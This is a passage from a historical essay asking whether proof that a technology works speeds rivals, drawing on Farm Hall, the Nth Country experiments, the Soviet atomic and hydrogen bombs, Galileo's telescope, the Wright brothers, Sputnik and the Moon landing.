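Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg killed the German bomb project rather than just standing aside from it. If he is right, we can learn nothing from Farm Hall about how fast physicists work things out, because all that changed between 6 and 14 August was what Heisenberg was willing to say. The evidence against Powers is considerable. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that Weizsäcker volunteered an idea for a reactor-made explosive to the army in 1940. They also quote a 1959 letter in which Max von Laue, an internee who had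 done no fission research, recalled that the story of physicists who had not wanted a bomb took shape in table talk after Hiroshima, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. On the night of 6 August, Erich Bagge, another internee, called Weizsäcker's version of the story absurd.

Heisenberg's own recollections were also inconsistent. On 6 August he said that the Foreign Office had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no with complete conviction. On 7 August he said he had told an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible.

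Heisenberg's remark that he had never worked it out is hard to reconcile with Powers's account, and also with Rose's, because he could not have been relying on a wrong answer if he had never worked one out. The remark fits best with part of Meyer and Schwarz's case. Heisenberg probably had the tools from 1940, may have had a rough figure at some point, and saw no use in going further until Hiroshima gave him a reason to finish.

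The news also removed a narrower doubt than the maxim implies. Harteck said that evening that the German physicists had known a bomb was possible in principle, and Heisenberg claimed to have given the education minister definite proof of it in 1942. They had not believed that anyone could build one during the war at a price a government would pay. Learning that a bomb works confirms both that it is possible and that it is practical, but a rival may have doubted only one of these.

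### Nine radar physicists in Philadelphia

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out that autumn to show how much outsiders could work out about the bomb. They had spent the war on radar and had no connection with the Manhattan Project. Five were junior faculty and four were graduate students, the youngest of them 22, and none was an expert on the topic he or she took. Led by William Stephens, an assistant professor, they held seminars based on pre-war papers and the Smyth Report, and by early 1946 they had a book manuscript.

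Their aim was political. Many scientists were arguing that there was no atomic secret to keep, and the head of the Pennsylvania physics department wrote in the introduction that any physicist of any nationality could have learned the same things from the same sources. The government's response gave his claim some support. Two senior scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, reviewed the chapter on weapons and found that it clearly broke their rules on what could be made public. One passage described, in simplified form, a principle that the government kept classified until 1951. When an official accused the group of having seen secret reports, Stephens replied that they had found one suspicious figure in the *New York Times* and one suspicious word in the dictionary.

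General Groves insisted on cutting the section, and the authors agreed. The book came out in late 1948 and hardly anyone noticed.

The seminars took only a few months, but the Smyth Report had told the group a great deal about method, and they may have had other help. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, suspected without proof that they had tried out guesses on former project physicists and watched how they reacted. Los Alamos's director worried that the censors could give away information in a similar way, because telling the group exactly which lines to delete would have shown them which lines were right.

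### Three young physicists at Livermore

The Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, took precautions against this kind of leak when it ran a more formal test in the 1960s. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), from which government reviewers cut nearly all the technical content.

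In the spring of 1964 the laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They and the committee overseeing them had to communicate in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

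The laboratory had expected the work to take one year. It took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort, ending in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. Dobson and Selden learned only after their final briefing that their device would have worked, with an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima. They could have finished much sooner with a simpler design but preferred a harder one, partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers observed that a real government might care more about quick results.

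The participants compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people, more experience and a stronger motive. They wrote that their own advantages were "knowing that a bomb could be built" and having the large technical literature published since 1945. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. That would have required a second team with the same literature but no knowledge that a bomb was possible, and by 1964 every physicist knew. The literature probably helped more. It covered explosives, shock waves and reactors, which the Los Alamos scientists had largely had to investigate for themselves, whereas knowing that a bomb could work would have made little difference to two men already being paid to design one.

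### A design is not a factory

The three groups total only 22 people, and fewer than that count, because at Farm Hall only Heisenberg is known to have produced the calculation. The Livermore physicists were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary report, doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. A seminar that tried to reconstruct the bomb and failed would have left no manuscript for the government to censor, so it might be missing from the record. The British transcribed only the Farm Hall conversations that they thought had intelligence value.

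None of the 22 made anything, either. The Livermore report estimated that a plant to produce the explosive material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Frank told officials that even stolen blueprints might convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to transfer. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, judges that getting the material remains the main barrier to a bomb. He also quotes Groves testifying in 1945 that the "big secret" was that "the thing went off", and that the world's scientists had learned more from this than they could have from anything else. At about the same time, Groves was saying that rivals would need a generation, which is compatible with his testimony if the secret was a small part of the job.

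Once the German scientists held at Farm Hall believed the news of the atomic bomb, they talked less about physics than about workers, money and courage. Harteck said they could never have employed 56,000 workmen. Heisenberg said they would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000. Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, the physicists would have been executed.

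They also wondered how long the Russians would take. Heisenberg thought that Stalin had good men and that, apart from separating the isotopes, building a bomb was not very hard for anyone who understood fission. Weizsäcker and Karl Wirtz, another physicist in the group, decided it would take at least ten years, but the Russians did it in four.

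## The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. People who think a demonstration gives away the main secret cite this case more than any other. The case is hard to interpret because Soviet scientists had all four kinds of help, some of it years before Hiroshima.

### What Moscow knew before August 1945

By 1941, two physicists in Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had estimated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium, using a paper on calculating critical mass that Rudolf Peierls had published in 1940. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, describes their work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Their estimate was too low, like the one that had persuaded the British to try to build a bomb. Germany invaded before the two men could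 publish their result, and most of the research stopped.

Accounts differ on how good Soviet nuclear physics was. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, rank it with the best in the world. They work at the successor to the wartime laboratory, and they quote one of its physicists saying that without the war the Soviets would not have lagged behind the Americans at all. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books is less favorable. It describes nuclear physicists frustrated by slow news from abroad and by a particle accelerator that did not run normally until the end of 1940. On either account, the country had physicists who could use a foreign report if one arrived.

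In July 1941 a British committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium, which would take two or three years to produce. Churchill and Roosevelt both acted on this advice. A Soviet agent in London, almost certainly the civil servant John Cairncross, passed the report to Moscow, where it arrived in October and nobody acted on it. German armies were approaching the city, and a weapon three years away could not stop them. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the material from his British agents was suspiciously good. The Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a KGB officer who said Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work that "had no future".

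Some historians think this is unfair to Beria. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of the same book, argues that Beria himself started the atomic espionage and was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942. Both accounts could be true, since Beria could have collected reports eagerly and still distrusted them. Either way, Soviet leaders had an expert statement that a bomb was feasible, with a quantity and a timetable, and waited almost a year before ordering any research.

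Meanwhile, Georgii Flerov, a young physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics, concluded that there must be a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Stalin also received intelligence about German work. On 28 September 1942 he signed an order to resume research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead the work, read the MAUD report that autumn and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

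Kurchatov changed his mind nearly three years before Hiroshima, but his budget changed little. His laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project had about a thousand people in early 1945, or perhaps fewer. In May, the month the war in Europe ended, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more people for the laboratory.

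By this time the spies were supplying details of the American bomb and its planned test, as well as the opinion that a bomb was possible. Klaus Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Other reports gave the test date as 10 July, six days before the actual test, and the expected explosion as equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. Stalin probably saw this information on his way to the Potsdam conference, though Holloway is not certain. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam later remembered him saying there that they would have to speed up their own work, but he issued no order to do so until after Hiroshima.

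### "A Russian scale"

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme. It set up a nine-member Special Committee, of whom only Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were scientists, and a directorate to build and run the plants. Officials began to call the bomb "Problem Number One". According to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion* (1946), Stalin told him when they met on 25 January 1946 to work on "a Russian scale", with all necessary help and without trying to save money. The war had just killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and destroyed much of the country's industry.

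By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way. Holloway's figures show what they were doing.

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Looking for and mining uranium in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium production | about 100,000 |

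About half of the people working on the Soviet project were finding or digging uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get it. They knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a small mine in Czechoslovakia, but they did not find the large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany, until 1946. The Americans had ore from the Belgian Congo that was often more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%.

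Kurchatov's team started an experimental reactor in December 1946 and a plutonium-producing one in June 1948. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so in Moscow the project looked badly late. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces a CIA memorandum reporting that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

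The Americans started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, two years and seven months later. The Soviets took two years and eight months between the same two steps, although their scientists knew throughout that a bomb would work, had a description of one, and had read the official American account of how the factories were organised. The Soviet Union was poorer and had worse ore, so this help may have made up for those handicaps. But if doubt was what mainly slowed the Americans, a follower without it should have been faster. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country since has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project.

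### What each kind of help saved

The only dated estimate of how much time espionage saved comes from the Carnegie Corporation's summary of Holloway's book. According to the summary, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That would mean the spies saved between about sixteen months and a little over three years. Holloway himself allows for anything from months to years. The estimate assumes that Hiroshima still happened, so it does not show how much time the Soviet Union saved by knowing that the bomb worked.

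Fuchs's most useful contribution was probably a warning about plutonium. Its atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which would make a simple bomb go off too early and fizzle, so designers have to squeeze the metal very quickly with explosives, a method called implosion. Los Alamos scientists discovered the problem in 1944 and needed about a year to develop a bomb that avoided it. Without the warning, Soviet scientists would not have found the problem until their reactor had made enough plutonium to study. A similar delay at that point would have moved their test to 1950 or later, close to the lower end of the estimate.

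Under pressure to be quick, Khariton and Kurchatov decided to copy the American design. *USSR Council of Ministers Resolution No. 1286-525ss/op of 21 June 1946* (Wilson Center, 1946) made this official, with the first planned bomb defined as the counterpart of the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico. But Khariton's team could not be sure Fuchs's description was reliable, so they checked everything themselves. Kurchatov wrote that espionage let them bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. He could not tell most of his staff where his ideas came from, and they admired his scientific intuition.

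Stolen information could also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs passed on mistaken American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. The Soviet leadership set up two groups and gave the material only to Zeldovich's. The other group, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, found that Zeldovich's design would not work. Sakharov then thought of a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

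The Smyth Report reached many more people. A Russian edition of about 30,000 copies went to scientists and engineers across the Soviet project, who consulted it when they ran into obstacles. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt later called it invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because it showed which approaches could succeed. He did not say how much time it would save.

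The censors tried to limit how much work the report would save other countries. They allowed a fact if competent scientists could deduce it from what they already knew and the news that the project had succeeded, or if fifteen scientists in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. They therefore assumed that Hiroshima had made some facts deducible, and they left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and bomb design that outsiders could not work out. They made at least one mistake, when Groves had a sentence about waste products that build up in a reactor and choke the reaction removed from the commercial edition. The Russian translators compared the two versions, noticed the gap and realised that the point was important.

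Some of the German help is easier to measure. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it home. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this saved a year on the experimental reactor. The Americans had already taken 1,000 tons from what became the Soviet zone. About 200 Germans also went to the Soviet Union, some unwillingly, and Nikolaus Riehl's group produced uranium metal for the reactors. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, suggests that German expertise jump-started the Soviet programme. He relies partly on a claim that Heisenberg was about to build a bomb when the Americans captured him, but the Farm Hall recordings contradict that claim.

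These savings cannot simply be added up. Saving a year on the experimental reactor brings the test forward by a year only if the next stage is ready to begin, and finishing the bomb design sooner does not bring it forward if the builders are still waiting for plutonium. The team separated its first plutonium metal in mid-1949 and tested the bomb that August. The design was apparently ready by the time the plutonium arrived, which suggests that in the end the plutonium supply determined the date of the test.

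### What the Americans expected

Many Americans tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and Gordin has collected their forecasts. The table gives each one converted to a calendar year.

| Forecaster | When | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
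| General Groves | September 1945 | About 1955 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |

Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later called this a bad guess. President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union, was one of the few whose guess was, if anything, too early. He thought the Russians might build a bomb in three years, as Time's *World War III Preview* reported. Before Hiroshima, Franck and colleagues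 had come as close as anybody, with an estimate of three or four years.

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Bethe was one exception, since he had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos and still said five years. Groves based his long estimate less on scientific secrecy than on industry and uranium. He allowed the Soviets three years for the science, but he doubted their industry and knew, as most forecasters did not, that an Anglo-American trust he had set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

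Both obstacles were real, and Gordin thinks they slowed the Soviet project more than anything else. But "known" uranium was a poor guide to how much existed, because the metal had few uses before the war and hardly anyone had searched for it. Groves also judged Soviet industry by what a normal government could ask of it, while Stalin could take factories from Germany, send prisoners to the mines and ignore the needs of civilians. Groves knew about the Soviet spies but seems to have left them out of his calculation. Gordin explains the physicists' better forecasts by saying that terror could speed up everything except the physics. That does not fit the order of events very well, since the Soviet physicists spent much of the time waiting for uranium and plutonium. The forecasts may have been closer mainly because they ignored the delays Groves worried about, most of which Stalin overcame.

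The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake. Late in 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, enough for perhaps 60 tons of uranium, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The analysts did not believe the Soviets had that much ore, so they relied on pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly. They also thought the ore shortage cancelled out any gains from spies or German scientists. On 24 August 1949, five days before the test, the CIA was still predicting a Soviet bomb in mid-1953. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, analysts repeated that date three days before Truman announced the test.

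Steury blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, which he says left out Soviet gains from publications, spies and Germans, and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could work. But the timetable was rather accurate. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, and calculated that January 1950 was the earliest possible date for a bomb. The Soviets had reached that stage six months earlier, and starting the American timetable from the right month gives a date in the summer of 1949. The analysts were wrong mostly because they didn't know about the reactor, and then because they added years for a shortage of ore. Whatever advantage the Soviets had from knowing that a bomb worked, they didn't finish the last part of the job faster than the Americans had.

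### Priority and knowledge

The project had about a thousand people before Hiroshima and hundreds of thousands a few years after it. Since Kurchatov already believed that a bomb was feasible and had a description of one, this growth supports the view that the explosion changed the Soviet Union's priorities much more than its knowledge. The end of the war could also explain the growth, since it freed workers and money, but Kurchatov and Beria had made their modest request just as the fighting in Europe was ending, so peace alone does not seem to have persuaded anyone to ask for a crash programme.

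Stalin did learn some things from Hiroshima. The bomb was about three times as powerful as the test his agents had predicted, and it had destroyed a city. Holloway believes it came as a shock, and that Stalin feared the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement. In the terms of the research models, this raised the value of success more than its probability. The explosion must also have made the intelligence more believable. Beria had suspected that his agents' reports were a trap, and after 6 August nobody could think the whole subject was one. Here feasibility information was valuable mainly because it made the Soviet leaders trust method information they already had. A rival without spies would not have gained this benefit.

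The Soviet Union mobilized to build a hydrogen bomb before anyone had shown that one could work. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists concluded that such a bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead, but Beria was busy with the atomic test and did nothing. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets learned from this only that a rival meant to try, not whether the bomb could work, since no such weapon existed and the Americans did not yet have a design that worked. Beria immediately asked Kurchatov to draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within about four weeks. In his covering letter, Beria explained that the bomb would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed one because the enemy was going to have it.

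The proof came in November 1952, when the Americans exploded a ten-megaton device, but Soviet officials were not sure that it had been a hydrogen bomb, did not know how powerful it was, and paid it little attention. By the American tests in the spring of 1954, Soviet aircraft were collecting radioactive dust from the air, and scientists could tell what kind of weapon had produced it. Holloway thinks that these tests prompted Soviet physicists to find the more powerful two-stage design, which they tested in November 1955. He sees no sign that they got it from the dust or from spies. In a letter that month, Kurchatov, Khariton and two officials told the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans used the same principle, but thought so because of the size of the American explosions.

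Soviet physicists learned from American testing that very large explosions were possible, and they had a working design about twenty months later. This is probably the best Soviet evidence that knowing something works can help people find a method. But the physicists had been studying hydrogen bombs for years, had already tested a smaller one, and had just acquired a powerful computer for the calculations, so they might have found the design at about the same time without any American test.

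## The telescope, the aeroplane, Sputnik and the Moon landing compared

The Soviet bomb project had every kind of help at once, but rivals in these four cases got a different mix. Galileo heard about the telescope months before one reached Venice. French aviators had photographs and a patent showing how the Wright brothers controlled their machines, but doubted that the brothers had flown. The Americans were already planning a satellite when Sputnik went up. No second country has landed people on the Moon, although the United States showed in 1969 that it was possible.

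### How much Galileo knew

At the end of September 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker from the Dutch province of Zeeland, showed a spyglass to Count Maurits of Nassau in The Hague. He asked the Dutch government for a patent and did not get one, partly because the device was so easy to copy. *The origins of the telescope* (van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010) recounts that officials in Zeeland had warned The Hague that people would try to duplicate the technique once they knew it existed, especially if they had seen the shape of the tube, which gave them a clue to the design.

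The news reached Venice by early November. Paolo Sarpi, a theologian who advised the Venetian government, had once thought of a similar device but had not tried to build it because the work looked laborious. He found the reports credible but refused to theorise about something he had not seen, and decided to wait for the device to spread across Europe. His friend Galileo, then a professor of mathematics at nearby Padua, probably heard the news from him. Neither is known to have built a telescope before July 1609.

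The historian Eileen Reeves attributes the delay to what the Italians already believed. Reports of miraculous optical devices were so common that Sarpi, and presumably Galileo, had learned to distrust them. Italians who were trying to see distant things had also put their hopes in large curved mirrors, which need a far more accurate surface than lenses do. Still, the news made Sarpi curious enough to write to Paris for more details in March.

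In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo answered a critic who had called the telescope his foster child. He also addressed the objection that knowing something is possible is a great help in attempting it. He wrote that he had heard in Venice that a Fleming had given Count Maurits a glass that made distant things look near, and "that was all". He went home, solved the problem that night and built a spyglass the next day. He granted that he might never have thought about it without the news, but insisted that the news gave him only the will to try.

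Galileo reasoned that the telescope must use either one glass or several. A flat glass changes nothing, a concave one makes things look smaller, and a convex one makes them larger but blurred, so one glass is not enough. Adding a flat glass to either of the others would not help, which left a convex and a concave glass together.

The argument has two gaps. Galileo assumed that the device used lenses, although the Italians had mostly been thinking about mirrors. He also passed over the combination of two convex lenses, which works and which astronomers later preferred, although it turns the image upside down. He reached the right pair so directly that he had probably heard something about it.

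Galileo also challenged his critics to rebuild Archytas's flying dove, or the mirror with which Archimedes lit fires at a distance, using the same kind of certainty that the device had worked. His challenge is not very convincing, because both devices are probably legends that never worked.

Mario Biagioli, writing in van Helden and colleagues, thinks Galileo knew much more than he admitted. His main evidence is a letter of 21 July 1609, in which Sarpi reported that a spyglass had arrived in Italy and called it beautiful but useless in war. A foreigner had brought one to Venice and wanted 1,000 gold coins for the secret, and the government asked Sarpi to test it. According to Sarpi's friend and biographer Fulgenzio Micanzio, Sarpi was not allowed to open the tube, so he guessed how it worked and told Galileo, who thought the guess was right. Galileo's account book puts him in Padua on 18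 July. Biagioli suggests that he went to Venice a day or two later, came home, and built his own spyglass around the 22nd.

Nobody has proved that Galileo saw the foreigner's instrument, and Micanzio wanted Sarpi to get some of the credit. But Albert van Helden also thinks that Sarpi must have told Galileo crucial details, such as the length of the tube, the curves of the lenses and the size of the opening. If they are right, nobody in Italy built a telescope in more than eight months of knowing only that the instrument existed, but Galileo built one about a day after he got a description.

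The size of the telescope's opening may have been the most useful detail for imitators. In 1589 the Neapolitan scholar Giambattista della Porta published a hint that a convex and a concave lens together would make distant things look larger and clear. When he saw a spyglass in August 1609 he called it a hoax taken from one of his own books, yet he had apparently not built one in twenty years. Rolf Willach measured old spectacle lenses and found that only the middle centimetre or so was accurate enough for a telescope, so the maker had to cover the rest. Scholars had been trying larger lenses and mirrors, and would have realised their mistake on seeing a spyglass with a small hole at the end.

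Galileo found it easier to copy the Dutch device than to improve it. On 24 August he presented the Venetian Senate with a spyglass that magnified eight or nine times, and the Senate gave him his post for life at double the salary. That was about the limit for the kind of lenses spectacle-makers sold. To go further he had to grind his own, and he made between 60 and 100 to get a handful good enough to show his discoveries. By January 1610 he had reached a magnification of 20, which nobody had shown him was possible, and could see moons around Jupiter.

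The English mathematician Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through a six-power telescope in the summer of 1609, before Galileo did. *Replication or Monopoly* cites an argument by Terrie Bloom that Harriot recognised the Moon's markings as uneven ground only after reading Galileo's book and seeing its engravings. If so, Harriot needed Galileo's account as well as a telescope to understand what he was seeing.

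### What the French learned by watching Wilbur Wright

Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905 they had an aeroplane that could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour. They then stopped flying until 1908 while they looked for buyers, because they feared that others would steal their technology, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird*. The Henry Ford museum's *The Wrights* says this secrecy foiled copycats but also led to doubts about whether the brothers had flown at all.

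The French knew a lot about the method before they believed the results. In 1903 Octave Chanute, an American engineer and friend of the Wrights, lectured in France on their gliders and showed photographs. In 1904 Robert Esnault-Pelterie built a glider from Chanute's description. The Wrights' patent on their control system, filed in 1903, came out in 1906, according to WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation*. It covered wing warping, in which the pilot twists the wings so that one side lifts more than the other, and a rudder used with it.

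American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* describes the French response as inexplicable. It says the French misread the clues, failed to match the Wrights' gliding, and concluded that the brothers had achieved nothing significant. That is hard to reconcile with Esnault-Pelterie's report, given in Dayton History Books, that his copy of the Wrights' glider performed as well as the original. Either way, the French did not go on from the glider to the Wrights' method of controlling a powered machine. American Heritage partly explains this by saying that the French thought of the aeroplane as a winged motor car that a chauffeur would steer through the sky. Anyone who thought of it that way would expect the rudder to turn the aircraft and would not see the purpose of warping the wings.

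Chanute expected news of the flights to get out soon. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905) he warned that any enterprising newspaper could expose them, but added that the brothers could keep their "secrets of construction". Instead, the patent office published the main secret of construction within a year, while Europe went on doubting the flights. In February 1906 the Paris edition of the New York Herald wrote that the brothers were "either fliers or liars", as *The Prize Patrol* records.

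Wilbur Wright was not sorry to hear of a French success. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from about the same time, he argued that if France had a practical machine, other European governments would have to come to the Wrights at once. He was counting on a demonstration to bring in buyers, and did not seem worried that it would also help competitors.

On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew two circuits of a racecourse near Le Mans, banking into each turn, while European pilots had been making flat, skidding turns. The Spectator (1908) wrote a week later that the French had generally disbelieved the reports from America and now enthusiastically admitted that Wilbur was ahead of everyone. Louis Blériot, a leading French pilot, said that "Monsieur Wright has us all in his hands", according to *He Flies*.

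The French already knew that aeroplanes could fly before Wilbur Wright arrived, because their own had been flying since 1906. Until November 1907 no European machine had stayed up for a full minute, but by 6 September 1908 Léon Delagrange could fly for almost thirty minutes (Historic Wings, 2016). That was only four weeks after Wilbur's first flight in France, probably too soon for Delagrange to have learned much from it. French flights were getting longer quickly before Wilbur arrived, and presumably would have continued to without him.

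When Wilbur Wright flew in France in 1908, aviators there had not settled how to turn. *Ailerons in France, used for turning, 1908* (2017), a blog post that translates French reports of the time, shows that some were close. Ailerons are small movable surfaces that do the same job as wing warping. Alberto Santos-Dumont fitted them in early 1907 to a machine that never flew, apparently so that it could turn. Blériot had them by the summer of 1908. Two weeks before Wilbur's flight, Ferdinand Ferber told a newspaper that he was steering with ailerons but thought he would go back to the rudder.

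By February 1909 the French journal *L'Aérophile* had explained that twisting the wings was more for turning than for staying level, and that the rudder only corrected the side effects of twisting them. Many French pilots had by then fitted warping wings or ailerons and were learning to turn with them. Blériot flew across the English Channel that July in a monoplane with warping wings.

French aviators therefore seem to have gained more from watching the control system at work than from learning that the Wrights were honest. Ferber had the right mechanism but was about to abandon it, and the flights showed him and others which approach to keep pursuing. In the research models' terms, this was method information, and it raised the hazard rate. Belief probably helped too, since people are unlikely to study the patent of someone they think is bluffing. If the French had trusted the reports in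 1905, they might have gone back to Chanute's photographs and worked out how to turn years earlier. The two effects can't be completely separated, because the French began to believe the Wrights on the same afternoon they first saw the control system at work.

A new industry of aeroplane makers started after the public exhibitions of 1908, according to *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013). The industry drew on decades of designs that experimenters had shared in journals, clubs and letters. Readers of those publications had much of what they needed to copy an aeroplane, but lacked a reason to invest in one.

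### What Sputnik changed in Washington

On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that would begin in July 1957. Within days a Soviet scientist, Leonid Sedov, said that the Soviet Union would launch one too. By the time Sputnik went up on 4 October 1957, specialists in both countries had considered a satellite feasible for at least two years.

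The Americans could perhaps have launched the first satellite. In September 1956 an Army rocket, the Jupiter-C, climbed to about 1,100 kilometres, and Wernher von Braun's engineers thought it could have put a satellite into orbit with a live final stage. But in 1955 the government had chosen the Navy-run Vanguard project over the Army's proposal, and it saw no need to hurry.

On 8 November 1957, five weeks after Sputnik and five days after the Soviet Union launched a second, half-ton satellite with a dog on board, the Defense Department told the Army to prepare a launch. Vanguard's first attempt exploded on the pad on 6 December. The Army put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik and 84 days after receiving its orders. Four months is one of the shortest catch-up times on record, but the Americans spent it getting permission and preparing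 a rocket they had already flown, rather than learning how to reach orbit.

Sputnik also revealed very little about the methods behind it. Anyone with a suitable radio could pick up its signal, and two physicists at Johns Hopkins University worked out its orbit from the way the pitch changed as it passed, but neither the signal nor the orbit showed how the Soviet rocket worked. However, the satellite weighed 84 kilograms, against about 10 for the one the American Vanguard rocket was meant to carry, and the Soviet Union had claimed only weeks earlier to have tested an intercontinental missile. Americans who had doubted the claim now had to take it seriously. As with the Wrights, the demonstration proved what its makers could do, and fear of Soviet missiles did more to increase budgets than any interest in satellites.

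Congress increased funding quickly after Sputnik. The government's aeronautics agency, NACA, received about $117 million for the 1958 fiscal year. NASA, which absorbed it in October 1958, received about $331 million for 1959, $524 million for 1960 and $964 million for 1961. Part of the first increase was for projects that NASA took over from the armed forces, so it overstates the new spending. In September 1958 Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised roughly a billion dollars for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. NASA's appropriation reached $5.25 billion by 1965, though most of the later growth followed President Kennedy's 1961 decision to go to the Moon.

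News of Sputnik reached every government at the same time, but France, the third country to launch a satellite on its own rocket, did not do so until November 1965. Japan and China followed in 1970. If the main obstacle had been doubt that it could be done, these countries should have launched much sooner after the United States did.

### The Moon landing and other feats with few followers

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and the United States landed five more crews by December 1972. Nobody has landed since. China plans to land a crew by 2030, about six decades after the existence proof.

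The Soviet Union approved its own crewed landing in 1964, five years before anyone had shown that one was possible, because Kennedy had announced that the Americans were going. Its N1 rocket failed in all four of its test flights, two of them after Armstrong's landing, and the Soviet leadership stopped the programme in 1974. By then the American landing had removed any remaining doubt that the goal was achievable, but it had also ended the chance to be first. A rival's success has the same mixed effect on Choi's trailing firm, and in the Soviet case the discouragement seems to have been stronger.

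The United States itself is an even clearer example. It knew a Moon landing was possible, and it had the drawings and, for some years, many of the people who had built the machines. But Apollo had cost about $25 billion in the dollars of the time, and NASA's budget had started to shrink before the first landing. With no rival close behind, American governments saw too little reason to pay for more landings. Any other country would have had to spend a similar amount, with less experience and for less prestige.

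Other feats have had equally little effect. In January 1960 Jacques Piccard and Don Walsh took the diving vessel *Trieste* to the deepest known point in the ocean. Nobody else went there until 2012.

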